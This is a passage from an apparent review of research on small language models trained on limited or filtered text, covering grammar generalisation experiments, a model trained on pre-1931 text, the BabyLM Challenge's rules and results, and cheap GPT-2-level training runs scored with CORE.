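score(phrase) = (1/length) × log[p(phrase | preceding words) / p(phrase | word frequencies alone)]

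Models trained on the full corpus averaged about 70%, and models trained without the construction averaged 47%. Models that only count two-word or four-word sequences scored 0%. Misra and Mahowald give the chance level as 6.25% (one half to the fourth power), which assumes that the four comparisons are independent. But all four involve the same correct phrase, so a model that ranked the five phrases at random would put the correct one first 20% of the time. The 47% score is well above both figures.

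The search might have missed a few examples, so Misra and Mahowald also trained models on corpora in which they had scrambled 300 of the phrases. These models did hardly any better on scrambled phrases, so a few hundred missed examples probably can't explain the 47%.

Misra and Mahowald made further deletions to find out what the models had generalised from. With the construction already removed, scores fell further when they also removed phrases like "a few plums" or sentences that treat a quantity as singular, such as "6 months is a long time". Removing phrases like "the beautiful five days" had almost no effect, although they look most like the missing construction. In the corpus, adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 15 times as often as numbers do, and scores also fell when the researchers made the two equally common. Deleting the same amount of text at random lowered scores less. The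 models seem to have relied on both a real grammatical parallel and a crude preference about word order.

### How general the grammatical result is

In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) used the same method on a wider range of grammar. For example, they removed every sentence whose subject contains a prepositional phrase, as in "the keys on the table", and then tested whether a model could still match verbs to such subjects. They conclude that models can learn from *indirect evidence*, meaning sentences that don't contain the construction but still provide information about it. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), which covers the same work, describes the effect of filtering on grammatical judgements as quite low.

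Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for those informative sentences. They trained models of the same design, with about 67 million parameters, on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each of the 15 phenomena that Patil and colleagues had studied, they estimated how much each training sentence strengthened the model's preference for the correct sentence in a minimal pair. They then set aside the direct examples, removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, and trained the model again.

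Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than after removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The influential sentences tended to share part of the construction's structure. One test pair has a long subject that includes "patients who can sell some couch", and the model has to choose between "themselves" and "itself". A helpful training sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which has the same kind of link between subject and pronoun but no clause separating them.

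Dai and colleagues' results also show that a good score can depend heavily on indirect evidence. Their models scored 82% on a set of pairs involving "only", but removing the indirect evidence lowered the score by 42 points more than random deletion did. On some other phenomena, the unfiltered models had little ability to lose, scoring just 55% on one and 31% on another. Dai and colleagues also note that a few of the filters remove a construction only when it includes words from the test. A model can then pass by applying a familiar construction to new words, which is easier than working out an unseen one.

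Other studies are less encouraging. According to Dai and colleagues, *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) found that models generalised only weakly and failed on several constructions. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) found that removing direct evidence had no consistent effect. In some cases removing it seemed to help, possibly because the deleted sentences were complex and the remaining text was easier to learn from. Small models often generalise from indirect evidence, but whether they do depends on the construction.

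### A model whose text stops in 1930

Another way to leave knowledge out is to train only on text from before a cut-off date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model on English text from before 1931. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, both about three times the figures for the largest LittleLearner. By the standards of the other studies, it is neither small nor trained on limited data. They also trained a second model, with the same design and amount of computation, on recent web pages.

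Talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, but leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two did similarly well on language understanding and basic numeracy. Part of the remaining gap may come from poor scans of old books. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, models trained on scanned text reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

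Differences in style may also matter. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found that models trained mainly on modern text could score below chance on some historical questions because they assigned higher probabilities to modern-sounding answers. Talkie may have the opposite problem on modern tests.

The most interesting experiment used Python, which did not exist in 1930. Levine and colleagues showed their pre-1931 models a few Python functions and gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved a small share of the problems, far below that of the modern models, and the share rose slowly with scale. Every correct program was either a single line or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus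 sign. This is few-shot rather than zero-shot, and the decoder differs very little from the example, but choosing the right change suggests some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation.

The date filter let some later text through, probably in misdated documents and modern introductions to old books, so Talkie can reproduce facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the founding of the United Nations. This makes it harder to rule out that the training text also included some programming, although the simplicity of Talkie's programs suggests there can't have been much.

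*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes a smaller historical model, about the size of GPT-2, trained on books from 1880 to 1914. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models with 47 million to 349 million parameters, trained on 6.7 billion tokens of Polish from before 1918. When continuing text in the old spelling, the largest of these modernised 3% of the relevant words, compared with 45% and 77% for two modern Polish models. This shows how closely a small model follows the style of its training text, but not whether it can do anything that text contains no examples of.

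### Why grammar and mathematics came out differently

The tests are one possible reason. Grammar tests only compare probabilities, while Li and colleagues' mathematics tests require an exact written answer, so a model with partial knowledge may do well in grammar but fail in mathematics.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained small models on chess games in which neither king is ever in check, then gave them positions with a check. When only legal replies were compared, these models ranked the move from the actual game highest in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on ordinary games. By that measure, leaving out check hardly mattered. But a related model, which had seen replies to check in its text but had never been trained to predict them, gave about half its probability to moves that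 ignored the check, compared with 2% for a fully trained model. LittleLearner might therefore look better if it only had to choose between a correct answer and a wrong answer that is close to it.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether the question format could explain the low scores of models whose training text left out certain biological knowledge. Practice with multiple-choice questions did not bring the filtered model's score close to the unfiltered model's, so its low score seemed to come from missing knowledge rather than from the format.

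The experiments also removed very different amounts of text. Misra and Mahowald removed 0.02% of utterances. By Li and colleagues' figures, fewer than 4% of FineWeb-Edu's passages reached the third of their five filters. A model missing one construction can still learn from the rest of the language, whereas LittleLearner's training text lacked nearly everything that resembles grade 8 mathematics.

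The most important factor is probably how closely the missing skill resembles what is left. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) tested this within arithmetic by training models on sums such as 2−1+4+5=10. The training set left out every problem that used zero as a number but kept answers like 10 that contain the digit. Models the size of GPT-2 failed on problems with zero, whether or not they had first been trained on ordinary English. When a different digit was held out in the same way, the models could still solve problems that used it. Most digits behave much like their neighbours, but zero has special properties, such as leaving a number unchanged when added. The models had trained on thousands of sums, so these results aren't zero-shot in the strict sense. They do suggest that the important difference is between filling a gap in a familiar pattern and working out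 a new one, rather than between grammar and mathematics.

### Whether the filter removed needed stepping stones

Grade 8 mathematics builds on grades 6 and 7, which the LittleLearner filter also removed. The model's failure at grade 8 may therefore show only that it couldn't make up three missing grades at once, which reveals little about whether it could make up one. Problems from grades 6 and 7 are a fairer test, but they overlap with elementary arithmetic. A better experiment would leave out only the grade 8 text.

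Results from other small models support part of this objection. In the grammar experiments, removing related constructions weakened the models' ability to generalise. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) found that filtering could make a model with 11.5 million parameters lose a rare pronoun rule by changing the surrounding statistics, even when every example of the rule remained. A filter as broad as Li and colleagues' could easily have damaged skills it wasn't meant to affect.

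But related knowledge is not always enough. Marosi and Antal also trained models on molecules written as strings of characters, in which a digit marks the point where a ring of atoms closes. They left these digits in the strings but never trained the model to predict them. The model gave the correct digit a probability of only 0.0004, even though all the related knowledge was available. After two training steps that included predicting the digits, the probability rose to 0.36.

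The chess models also recovered quickly once training included replies to check, reaching the target level with less than 1% of the data a new model needed, or 3% to 7.5% counting some preparatory steps. They needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn an invented rule that was equally hard for a new model. So the earlier training had prepared them specifically for the missing skill, even though they couldn't yet perform it.

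Models trained on text with medical content filtered out also showed low ability and fast recovery. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that this filtering was more effective on larger models. Their largest filtered model performed in medicine as if it had been trained with 7,000 times less computation. Marosi and Antal note that further training restored the ability with less than 0.2% as many tokens as the original pretraining.

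LittleLearner's near-zero score at grade 8 therefore doesn't show how much useful preparation the model has, if any. Researchers could test this by continuing ordinary training on the removed pages and comparing how much text LittleLearner and a new model each need to reach the same score. Reinforcement learning on problems LittleLearner can already sometimes solve doesn't answer that question.

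## Shared competitions on a child-sized word budget

Most of the studies so far compare a few models trained by one group. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, fixes the amount of training text at 10 million or 100 million words and lets entrants choose nearly everything else. Many groups have competed for the highest score, so the results give a good idea of what small models can learn from that much text.

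### Rules and training text

The competition has two main tracks. Strict-Small allows 10 million words of training text and Strict allows 100 million. The organisers provide a corpus for each track. Entrants had to use it in 2023, but since 2024 they have been free to replace it with other text of the same length.

More than half of the corpus is transcribed speech and subtitles, because most of the language children encounter is spoken. In 2024, the organisers raised the share of child-oriented material from 39% to 70%, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Mueller, Ross and colleagues, 2024). The table shows the first and latest versions of the 100-million-word corpus.

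| Source | Million words, 2023 | Million words, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with children | 4.2 | 28.4 |
| Other conversations | 9.3 | 7.8 |
| Film subtitles | 31.3 | 21.8 |
| Educational video subtitles | 10.2 | – |
| Children's books | 8.8 | 25.5 |
| Other books | 9.5 | – |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 14.7 | 15.3 |
| Wikipedia | 10.1 | – |

The 2026 version also leaves out some offensive text. Choshen and colleagues cite an analysis which found that the earlier corpus, though supposedly suitable for children, contained more hateful sentences than the text used for larger models such as BERT.

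In the first two years, models could train on the text any number of times. One 2024 entry, AntLM, did best with 72 passes. Mueller and colleagues found that entries with more training computation tended to score higher. Since 2025, the organisers have therefore capped the number of words a model processes, counting repeats, at ten times the word budget. They argue that children don't hear every sentence hundreds of times, and that long training runs favour well-funded groups. They still don't limit model size.

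### What counts toward the score

Meyer lists three kinds of test in the 2026 competition. Six tasks are zero-shot: BLiMP, its Supplement, EWoK, COMPS, Entity Tracking and the English part of Global PIQA. Seven more, from the GLUE and SuperGLUE collections, require fine-tuning. The remaining two measure *human-likeness*, or how closely a model's behaviour matches people's.

One human-likeness test uses reading times. People tend to slow down at words that a language model finds improbable, so the test measures how much the model's probabilities improve a prediction based on things like word length and frequency. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, give the formula:

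reading score = (R₁² − R₀²)/(1 − R₀²)

R₀² is the share of variation in reading times that the other factors explain, and R₁² is the share explained once the model's probabilities are added. If the share rises from 20% to 24%, the score is 0.04/0.80, or 5%. The other test correlates the order in which a model learns words with the order in which children learn them, and a correlation that isn't statistically significant counts as zero.

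We can infer little about a model's abilities from these scores, but they affect its ranking. The overall score in 2026 is the average of nine results, two of which are for human-likeness. In 2025, the human-likeness average counted as much as the average for all the language tasks. The weights can change the order of the entries. Yang and colleagues' best model, developed by an automated research system called Qiushi Engine, had the highest overall score in Strict-Small on 8 September 2026, at 42.25. A model described in *Augustinian BabyLM* (Bylinina, 2026) scored 40.62 in July. Its human-likeness average was 12.2, compared with 4.1 for the Qiushi model, so with the 2025 weights it would have led by about two points.

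The organisers also keep some tests secret until shortly before the deadline, so entrants can't tune their models to them. The hidden tests were EWoK in 2024, three tests including COMPS and past-tense formation in 2025, and Global PIQA in 2026.

### GPT-BERT

The strongest entry so far has been Charpentier and Samuel's GPT-BERT, which won both text tracks in 2024. It combines the next-word prediction of GPT with the fill-in-the-blank training of BERT. An ordinary masked model predicts a hidden token at that token's own position, but GPT-BERT predicts it one position earlier, as a next-word model would. The two tasks then have the same form of output, so a single network can learn both from two copies of the text, one with hidden tokens and one without. Charpentier and Samuel found that one part next-word prediction to seven parts fill-in-the-blank worked well on a range of tasks. Evaluators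 can score the finished model as either a next-word model or a masked one. The rest of the design comes largely from LTG-BERT, an earlier model for small corpora that was also the basis of the 2023 winner.

GPT-BERT became a baseline in 2025, with about 31 million parameters for the smaller word budget and 120 million for the larger. Charpentier and colleagues report that the best of several versions averaged 63.0 on the language tasks in the Strict track, compared with 58.4 for the winning entry.

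### Grammar

Small models come closest to people and to large models in grammar. In 2023, Warstadt and colleagues reported that the winning models scored higher on the competition's tests than Llama 2, a Meta model trained on trillions of words. The best results the next year were even higher.

| 2024 entry | Words | BLiMP | BLiMP Supplement | EWoK | GLUE (fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86.1% | 76.8% | 58.4% | 81.5 |
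| BabbleGPT | 100 million | 77.9% | 69.5% | 52.0% | 71.7 |
| Best baseline | 100 million | 69.2% | 66.5% | 51.9% | 68.4 |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81.2% | 69.4% | 54.6% | 76.5 |
| DeBaby | 10 million | 74.2% | 63.7% | 54.3% | 73.7 |
| Best baseline | 10 million | 69.8% | 59.5% | 50.7% | 63.3 |

GPT-BERT scored 86.1% on BLiMP, 2.5 points below the 88.6% that individual people scored. The comparison slightly favours the model, because the organisers removed test items containing words that were rare or absent in their training corpora, while the human figure is for the full test. The model's score is only about two points above what simple rules about word positions and endings can achieve.

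Several entries have matched much larger models on BLiMP. In 2024, one model trained on 10 million words beat the organisers' Llama reference model. In 2025, some entries trained on 100 million words were comparable to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, though they fell short of it on the fine-tuned tasks. A model therefore doesn't need billions of parameters to do well on BLiMP, but matching Llama there doesn't show that the small models are as good at language in general, since Llama's score was apparently not very high. If the 2024 entry was GPT-BERT, the Llama reference model scored below 81.2%.

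BLiMP scores have not kept rising. In the September 2026 ranking, the ten leading Strict-Small models that Yang and colleagues compare scored between 67.1% and 73.1%. In the Strict track, four models from *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) scored between 78.9% and 80.6%, and two of them ranked sixth and seventh of 55 overall. A version of GPT-BERT trained on 10 million words scored 71.7%, almost ten points less than its 2024 predecessor. The limit on repeated passes is probably one reason, but the developers of the 2024 winner also chose their own training text, and the organisers have since rewritten the evaluation program.

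At this scale, a model's design can matter more than its size. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) describes a model with only 12 million parameters that scored 71.2% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words, compared with 65.2% for the GPT-2 baseline, which is roughly ten times as large. There is a lower limit to size, however. In *URCHIN*, Chiang (2026) trained a model with 4.2 million parameters, nearly all in the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back. It scored 61.3%, about the same as the 5-gram model.

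### World knowledge

Small models do much worse on tests of knowledge. The table shows two GPT-2 baselines from 2026, as Chiang reports them, and the best model from Brasoveanu and colleagues, which has 304 million parameters.

| Zero-shot test | Guessing | GPT-2, 10 million words | GPT-2, 100 million words | Brasoveanu and colleagues, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | 50% | 65.2% | 74.7% | 79.5% |
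| BLiMP Supplement | 50% | 57.3% | 65.0% | 71.0% |
| EWoK | 50% | 50.6% | 54.4% | 59.5% |
| COMPS | 50% | 51.8% | 55.9% | 59.2% |
| Entity Tracking | 20% | 19.1% | 16.9% | 20.9% |
| Global PIQA | 37.5% | 35.1% | 36.6% | 36.2% |

Scores on EWoK have barely changed since the competition adopted it. Most entries in 2024 scored near 50%, and most in 2025 scored between 50% and 55%. The 59.5% in the table was the highest score in the Strict track when Brasoveanu and colleagues submitted their paper. Another of their models, trained on 10 million words, ranked sixth of 127 with 52.9%. People score 95%, and the best larger model scores 80%.

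A scoring error briefly inflated some EWoK scores in the 2024 results. Many teams with masked models reported scores of 60% to 70%. Mueller and colleagues found that the evaluation program always chose the same option when a model gave both options equal probability. Once the program broke ties at random, most of these scores fell to between 50% and 60%. The error didn't affect the other zero-shot tests.

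Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low scores. The corpus may not contain the knowledge that EWoK tests, or current designs may learn grammar more readily than facts about objects and people. The GPT-2 baselines provide some support for the first explanation, since the one trained on ten times as much text scored almost four points higher on EWoK. But that model also trained for much longer, so the gain could come partly from the extra training.

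Bylinina's experiment also suggests that pictures supply a little knowledge about objects that the models did not get from the text. Before training a masked model on about 10 million words, she set the starting values for many of its tokens using pictures of the things they name. This raised COMPS scores by 1.3 points on average and helped in all nine versions she tried, while BLiMP and EWoK scores showed no consistent change. The COMPS gain was 1.4 points on items that only test which object has a property and about 3.7 points on items that use an invented word for the object, but it disappeared when the invented-word items included distracting information.

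None of these models showed any sign of everyday reasoning on Global PIQA. Its English part has 103 questions with four options and 100 with two, so a score from guessing has a standard error of about 3.3 points. The ten leading Strict-Small entries scored between 36.1% and 40.7%, which puts the best about one standard error above the score expected from guessing.

### Conversation

A grammatical sentence can still be a poor contribution to a conversation if it is irrelevant or gives too little information. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that speakers expect each other to follow maxims, such as being truthful, staying relevant and saying as much as is needed but no more. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (Askari et al., 2025) tests models' grasp of these maxims by contrasting examples that follow a maxim with examples that break it.

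According to Charpentier and colleagues' summary, models trained on 100 million words did better than models trained on 10 million, but all were well below the level of children. They were weakest at judging whether a speaker had given the right amount of information. This is perhaps the hardest of the conversational maxims to learn from text, because how much is enough depends on what the listener already knows. The models improved more with scale at recognising false or irrelevant statements.

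The BLiMP Supplement includes some questions about dialogue, and scores on it seem to depend on how the training text is divided. Brasoveanu and colleagues trained a model first on separate lines, then with context from whole documents. It scored 8.5 points higher on the Supplement than a similar model trained without the switch, but 1.7 points lower on BLiMP. A model trained only on isolated lines can learn plenty about sentence structure, but it has little chance to learn which reply suits a question.

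### Learning curves

Since 2025, entrants have also had to submit *checkpoints*, saved copies of the model from different points in training. These show how each ability develops as the model processes more words, including repeats. Charpentier and colleagues found that BLiMP scores rose steadily in all the models, and EWoK scores also generally rose, within their narrow range.

Scores followed a different course on a test of forming the past tense of made-up words. A model assigns probabilities to several possible forms, such as "ved", "veeded" and "vode" for the invented verb "veed", and its score is the correlation between its preferences and people's. Scores did not improve over the first 10 million to 50 million words, then began to climb. The organisers suggest that models may at first memorise forms or apply a rule too widely, and only later learn the real pattern, but they call for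 further analysis.

This late improvement may not require 50 million different words, because a Strict-Small model has seen its whole corpus after 10 million and only repeats it from then on. In a similar test, models chose noun forms for invented adjectives, such as "cormasiveness" or "cormasivity" for "cormasive". Those scores weren't strongly related to the amount of training, so the delayed improvement may be specific to the past tense.

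Entity tracking had the strangest curve, with scores that started high, fell and then rose again, especially in the Strict track. Bylinina's results suggest that the high start may come from answer length rather than an ability to keep track of what is in a box. Her masked models scored about 42% before any training, more than twice the 20% expected from guessing, and their scores fell as they trained. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so it probably favours the shortest answer, which may be right more often than chance.

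Bylinina's models also did best on items with five moves and worst on items with none, even at the end of training. A model that was tracking the objects should show the opposite pattern. She concludes that entity-tracking scores from masked models should be disregarded. Her finding doesn't explain why scores recovered later in the 2025 curves, and next-word models may behave differently. But next-word models' scores can depend on the random seed. Brasoveanu and colleagues trained one such model three times with different seeds and got 20.8%, 20.8% and 33.6%. There is therefore little evidence that any of these models can track objects.

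### Why the organisers kept fine-tuning

The organisers have twice tested whether prompting could replace fine-tuning, which takes more compute. Before the 2024 competition, Mueller and colleagues tried the GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks both zero-shot and with worked examples in the prompt. Their baseline models often scored no better than chance. Charpentier and colleagues tried zero-shot prompts again for 2025 and concluded that the models had been trained on too little data for robust in-context learning. They kept fine-tuning but reduced the compute by using no more than 10,000 training examples per task.

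Their conclusion is plausible. The larger GPT-BERT baseline trains for 12,330 steps of 131,072 tokens each, or about 1.6 billion tokens, less than the 2.5 billion that in-context learning reportedly needs. However, they published no scores from these trials, and poor results with prompts could also mean that the models didn't recognise the format. The finding is better evidence that prompting is a bad way to test models of this size than that they lack the abilities.

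### Results in other languages

All the results so far are for English, which might be unusually easy or hard to learn from limited text. *BabyBabelLM* (2026) provides training text in 45 languages, with a target equivalent to 100 million English words for each. The 2026 competition used it for a new track in which entrants divide 100 million words among English, Dutch and Chinese.

A separate competition for Chinese drew 18 teams in its first year. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports results for language understanding, similarity to human language processing, and knowledge of Chinese characters. The winner for language understanding scored 61.0 but came sixth overall. A different model won the track on human processing, and a third came first for characters and overall. As in English, models that did well on one kind of test did not always do well on the others. The scores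 can't show whether Chinese is harder to learn than English, because the two languages were tested differently.

In the multilingual track, Chiang's model, with 4.2 million parameters, averaged 43.6 on the Chinese tests. A GPT-2 baseline trained on the same three languages averaged 43.3, though it scored higher across the three languages combined. If a model this small can match GPT-2 on Chinese, either GPT-2 learned little from the Chinese portion of its training text or the tests don't distinguish well between weak models.

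Grammar seems to be learnable in other languages too. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) describes a French model trained on at most 100 million words that chose the correct sentence in 86.0% of minimal pairs from Quebec French. The best score on the English version of BLiMP in the 2026 multilingual track was 80.8%. The French pairs may be easier, but the result shows that a model can score well on minimal pairs in a language other than English.

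### What a competition can and cannot show

GPT-BERT's 81.2% on BLiMP shows that 10 million words are enough to reach that score. Low scores are weaker evidence that the word limit is too small, since someone may still find a better method. But after three years in which many teams had an incentive to raise their EWoK scores, a small adjustment seems unlikely to bring those scores near human level.

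Competition results are much less useful for working out why one model beats another, because entries usually differ in several ways at once. Trained on 10 million words, Brasoveanu and colleagues' best model beat the GPT-2 baseline by 7.1 points on BLiMP. Their main innovation was a new form of attention, the mechanism that lets a model use information from earlier tokens. In their own experiments, a standard model scored 68.2%, three points above the official baseline, and the new attention raised this to 70.7%. The new attention may therefore account for only about 2.5 of the 7.1 points, and the two models in that comparison also differed in some other ways.

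The scoring method can affect a score as much as the choice of model. One of the 2025 GPT-BERT baselines averaged 63.0 on the language tasks when evaluators scored it as a masked model and 57.8 when they scored the same weights as a next-word model. That difference is larger than the gap between the baseline and the winning entry.

Statistical comparisons across many entries give only limited evidence about which methods work. Mueller and colleagues found that in 2024, new training objectives, datasets and architectures were associated with scores 3.5 to 4.8 points higher, while the popular strategy of ordering text from easy to hard showed no benefit. But teams choose their own methods, and a team that can design a new training objective may also be better at tuning everything else. The link between computation and scores was strong in 2024 and mostly absent in 2025, after the organisers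 capped the number of words processed. This suggests that some of the earlier gains came from longer training, though 2025 also had only half as many models.

Entrants can also see their public test results during development and submit the versions that do best. When Brasoveanu and colleagues repeated one training run with three seeds, BLiMP scores varied by 1.0 point and EWoK scores by 1.4. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, the eight leading Strict-Small models from other teams were only 1.13 points apart overall. Small differences in rank may therefore be due to luck, and the top score among 127 entries is probably somewhat higher than the same method would get if it were run again.

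Hidden tests should reveal whether models are too closely adapted to the public ones. Entries scored near chance on EWoK in 2024 and on Global PIQA in 2026, when those tests were new, but both require knowledge of the world, which models of this size lack anyway. A hidden test of grammar, with sentence types that entrants couldn't have prepared for, would be a better check on the competition's most impressive results.

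## Models trained on small amounts of ordinary web text

The BabyLM results do not show whether small models have so little world knowledge because 100 million words is too little text. Models trained on web pages can help answer that question, since their training text runs from hundreds of millions to tens of billions of tokens and has not been simplified or matched to a child's experience. Training one now costs less than $100, and hobbyists have trained many. Developers usually report only the CORE score, which combines zero-shot and few-shot tests.

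### What the CORE score measures

CORE comes from DCLM, a 2024 project that compared ways of choosing training text. It became popular among hobbyists through nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open-source code for training a small chatbot from scratch. As nanochat's *Leaderboard* notes, it covers 22 evaluations. The score is the average of their chance-centred accuracies:

CORE = (1/22) × Σ chance-centred accuracy on each evaluation

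The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, scores 0.2565. If a model reached that score by doing equally well on every evaluation, relative to chance, it would get 63% on a test with two options and 44% on a test with four.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| None (7 evaluations) | COPA (causes and effects), CoQA (questions about a passage), HellaSwag (what happens next), LAMBADA (last word of a passage), OpenBookQA (elementary science), Winograd and WinoGrande (what a pronoun or gap refers to) |
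| 3 (1 evaluation) | Logic puzzles from the American law school entrance test |
| 10 (14 evaluations) | ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, BoolQ, CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag again, *Jeopardy!*, PIQA, SQuAD (finding answers in a passage), and six tasks from a collection called BIG-bench, such as closing brackets and identifying languages |

Fifteen of the 22 evaluations use worked examples, so CORE is mainly a few-shot score. The small models that Muckatira and colleagues tested gained nothing from examples and sometimes got worse, so a low CORE score may hide some zero-shot ability. A rising score may reflect more knowledge or only better use of the prompt.

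### GPT-2's level for less than $100

In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 for a week on 32 of Google's TPU chips. Karpathy puts the cost at about $43,000. Willison (2025), in *nanochat*, reported that training a slightly better model took about 12 hours on eight rented Nvidia H100 chips and cost just under $300. By the end of January 2026, the time had fallen to 3.04 hours and the cost to about $73, according to figures from Karpathy quoted in Willison (2026).

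The nanochat leaderboard has since recorded faster runs. Apidog's *train your own chatgpt* lists a 1.65-hour run, which RepoPilot dates to 14 March 2026. At January's hourly price, that run would have cost about $40.

Other developers have spent more to train models that perform much better than GPT-2. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes little-lm, a 3.8-billion-parameter model that one person trained in 43 hours.

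| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate cost | CORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | 1.5 billion | – | $43,000 | 0.2565 |
| nanochat, 24 layers, January 2026 | – | – | $73 | 0.2585 |
| nanochat, 26 layers, February 2026 | – | 11.2 billion | $70 | 0.2578 |
| nanochat, 24 layers, March 2026 | – | – | $40 | 0.2626 |
| nanochat, 32 layers | 1.9 billion | 38 billion | $800 | 0.310 |
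| little-lm, first stage | 3.8 billion | 57.3 billion | $820 | 0.338 |
| little-lm, finished | 3.8 billion | 65.3 billion | $998 | 0.384 |

Training has become cheaper without a comparable fall in the amount of text used. nanochat's *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* attributes the lower cost to better chips, software, training algorithms and data. At four bytes per token, GPT-2's 40 GB of web pages would be roughly 10 billion tokens, about the same as the 11.2 billion that Vergnes gives for the 26-layer nanochat model. The best model in Chen's *Puro-2B* (2026) cost less than $6,900 and approaches the performance of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the Puro-2B models trained on as many as 1.4 trillion tokens.

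A related project, modded-nanogpt, provides better evidence that models can learn from less text. According to the project's description, as reproduced by Trendshift, its training method reaches a target loss with 0.73 billion tokens, while an earlier replication of GPT-2 needed 10 billion. The method therefore needs about a fourteenth as much text to predict text equally well, but the two models may still differ in their zero-shot abilities.

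Small differences in CORE are not informative either. The 24-layer nanochat model from January beat GPT-2 by 0.002, but a gain of 4.4 percentage points on a single two-option test would raise the score by 0.004.

Under the nanochat rules, entrants are asked to report loss as well as CORE, because CORE can be noisy. Among the leaderboard's first three nanochat entries, for example, the one with the lowest loss also has the lowest CORE score.

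### Which abilities improved

Little-lm's lead over GPT-2 is too large to be noise, but the average score doesn't show which tests it comes from. Little-lm averages 0.384 in chance-centred accuracy and GPT-2 averages 0.2565, a total difference of 2.8 over the 22 evaluations. If the two models scored the same on the seven zero-shot tests, an average gain of 0.19 on the other 15 would account for the whole lead. Little-lm more likely did better on both kinds of test.

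Little-lm's score rose from 0.338 to 0.384 in the last stage of its training, with only 14% more text. In the same stage, Vergnes doubled the amount of text the model could take in at once, from 1,024 tokens to 2,048. Ten worked examples that each include a passage and a question can easily exceed 1,024 tokens. The evaluation of *nanochat d24 base champion*, a model trained on one home graphics card, allows prompts of up to 5,120 tokens and skips longer ones. Little-lm's score may therefore have risen partly because the model could take in more of each prompt. That would improve its few-shot scores without adding to its knowledge or its zero-shot ability.

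Velasco and Roque's tests were all zero-shot, so their results give a cleaner breakdown of zero-shot abilities. Their 256-million-parameter model trained on the original web pages got 45% of the way from guessing to a perfect score on BLiMP but only 12% on EWoK, with PIQA and ARC-Easy in between. The model did much better on grammar than on knowledge, as in the BabyLM competition, even though its training text was full of facts.

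With more training text, some small models come close to models that are much larger or trained on far more data. *IMU-1* (Grigorev, 2026) describes a 430-million-parameter model trained on 72 billion tokens that approaches the benchmark scores of models trained on 56 times as many, or about 4 trillion. *CloverLM*, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on about 310 billion tokens, has zero-shot accuracy competitive with Meta's OPT-175B, which is over 40 times its size. OPT dates from 2022, so this comparison also reflects several years of improvements in data and methods.

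### Olmicro

Comparing models from different developers makes it hard to separate the effect of size from that of other differences. In November 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released five models that share a design and training recipe. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports their results on OlmoBaseEval, which covers multiple-choice questions, reading comprehension, mathematics and coding.

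These models are small but were trained on large amounts of data. According to PyTorchKR's *Olmicro* (2026), Ai2 used 2,000 pretraining tokens for each parameter outside the embedding table, about 100 times the amount usually considered the best use of a fixed computing budget. Even the smallest model was trained on nearly 40 times as much text as the 26-layer nanochat model.

| Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Total tokens | Share from the two later stages |
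|---|---|---|---|
| 275 million | 423 billion | 623 billion | 32% |
| 450 million | 754 billion | 954 billion | 21% |
| 810 million | 1.42 trillion | 1.62 trillion | 12% |
| 1.4 billion | 2.59 trillion | 2.79 trillion | 7% |
| 2.7 billion | 5.07 trillion | 5.27 trillion | 4% |

The average score rises from 27.4 for the smallest model to 56.5 for the largest, and a line fitted to the four smaller models predicts the largest one's score to within 0.3 points. Ai2 found many of the abilities already present at 275 million parameters, with multiple-choice scores well above chance. The average isn't a zero-shot score, because it combines tests with different kinds of prompt, and it could hide a sudden improvement on a single task.

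The largest model was also pretrained on 12 times as much text as the smallest, so the trend reflects both size and data. After pretraining, every model was trained on 100 billion tokens of curated text and another 100 billion to extend the length of text it could handle. These stages made up nearly a third of the smallest model's training but only 4% of the largest's. If the curated text improves test results, it probably helps the small models most, and it may account for much of the ability Ai2 found at 275 million parameters.

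Olmicro responded much better to reinforcement learning than LittleLearner did. Local Model Watch's *Ai2、小型ハイブリッドモデル群Olmicroをオープン公開* (2026) reports that the largest model's score on MATH-500, a set of high-school and competition problems, rose from 37.4% to 77.3%. Scores at least doubled at every size after only 400 training steps. Olmicro's pretraining presumably included the kind of mathematics that LittleLearner's left out, so its final scores are weak evidence of what a small model learns from ordinary text alone.

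### Reading the same text many times

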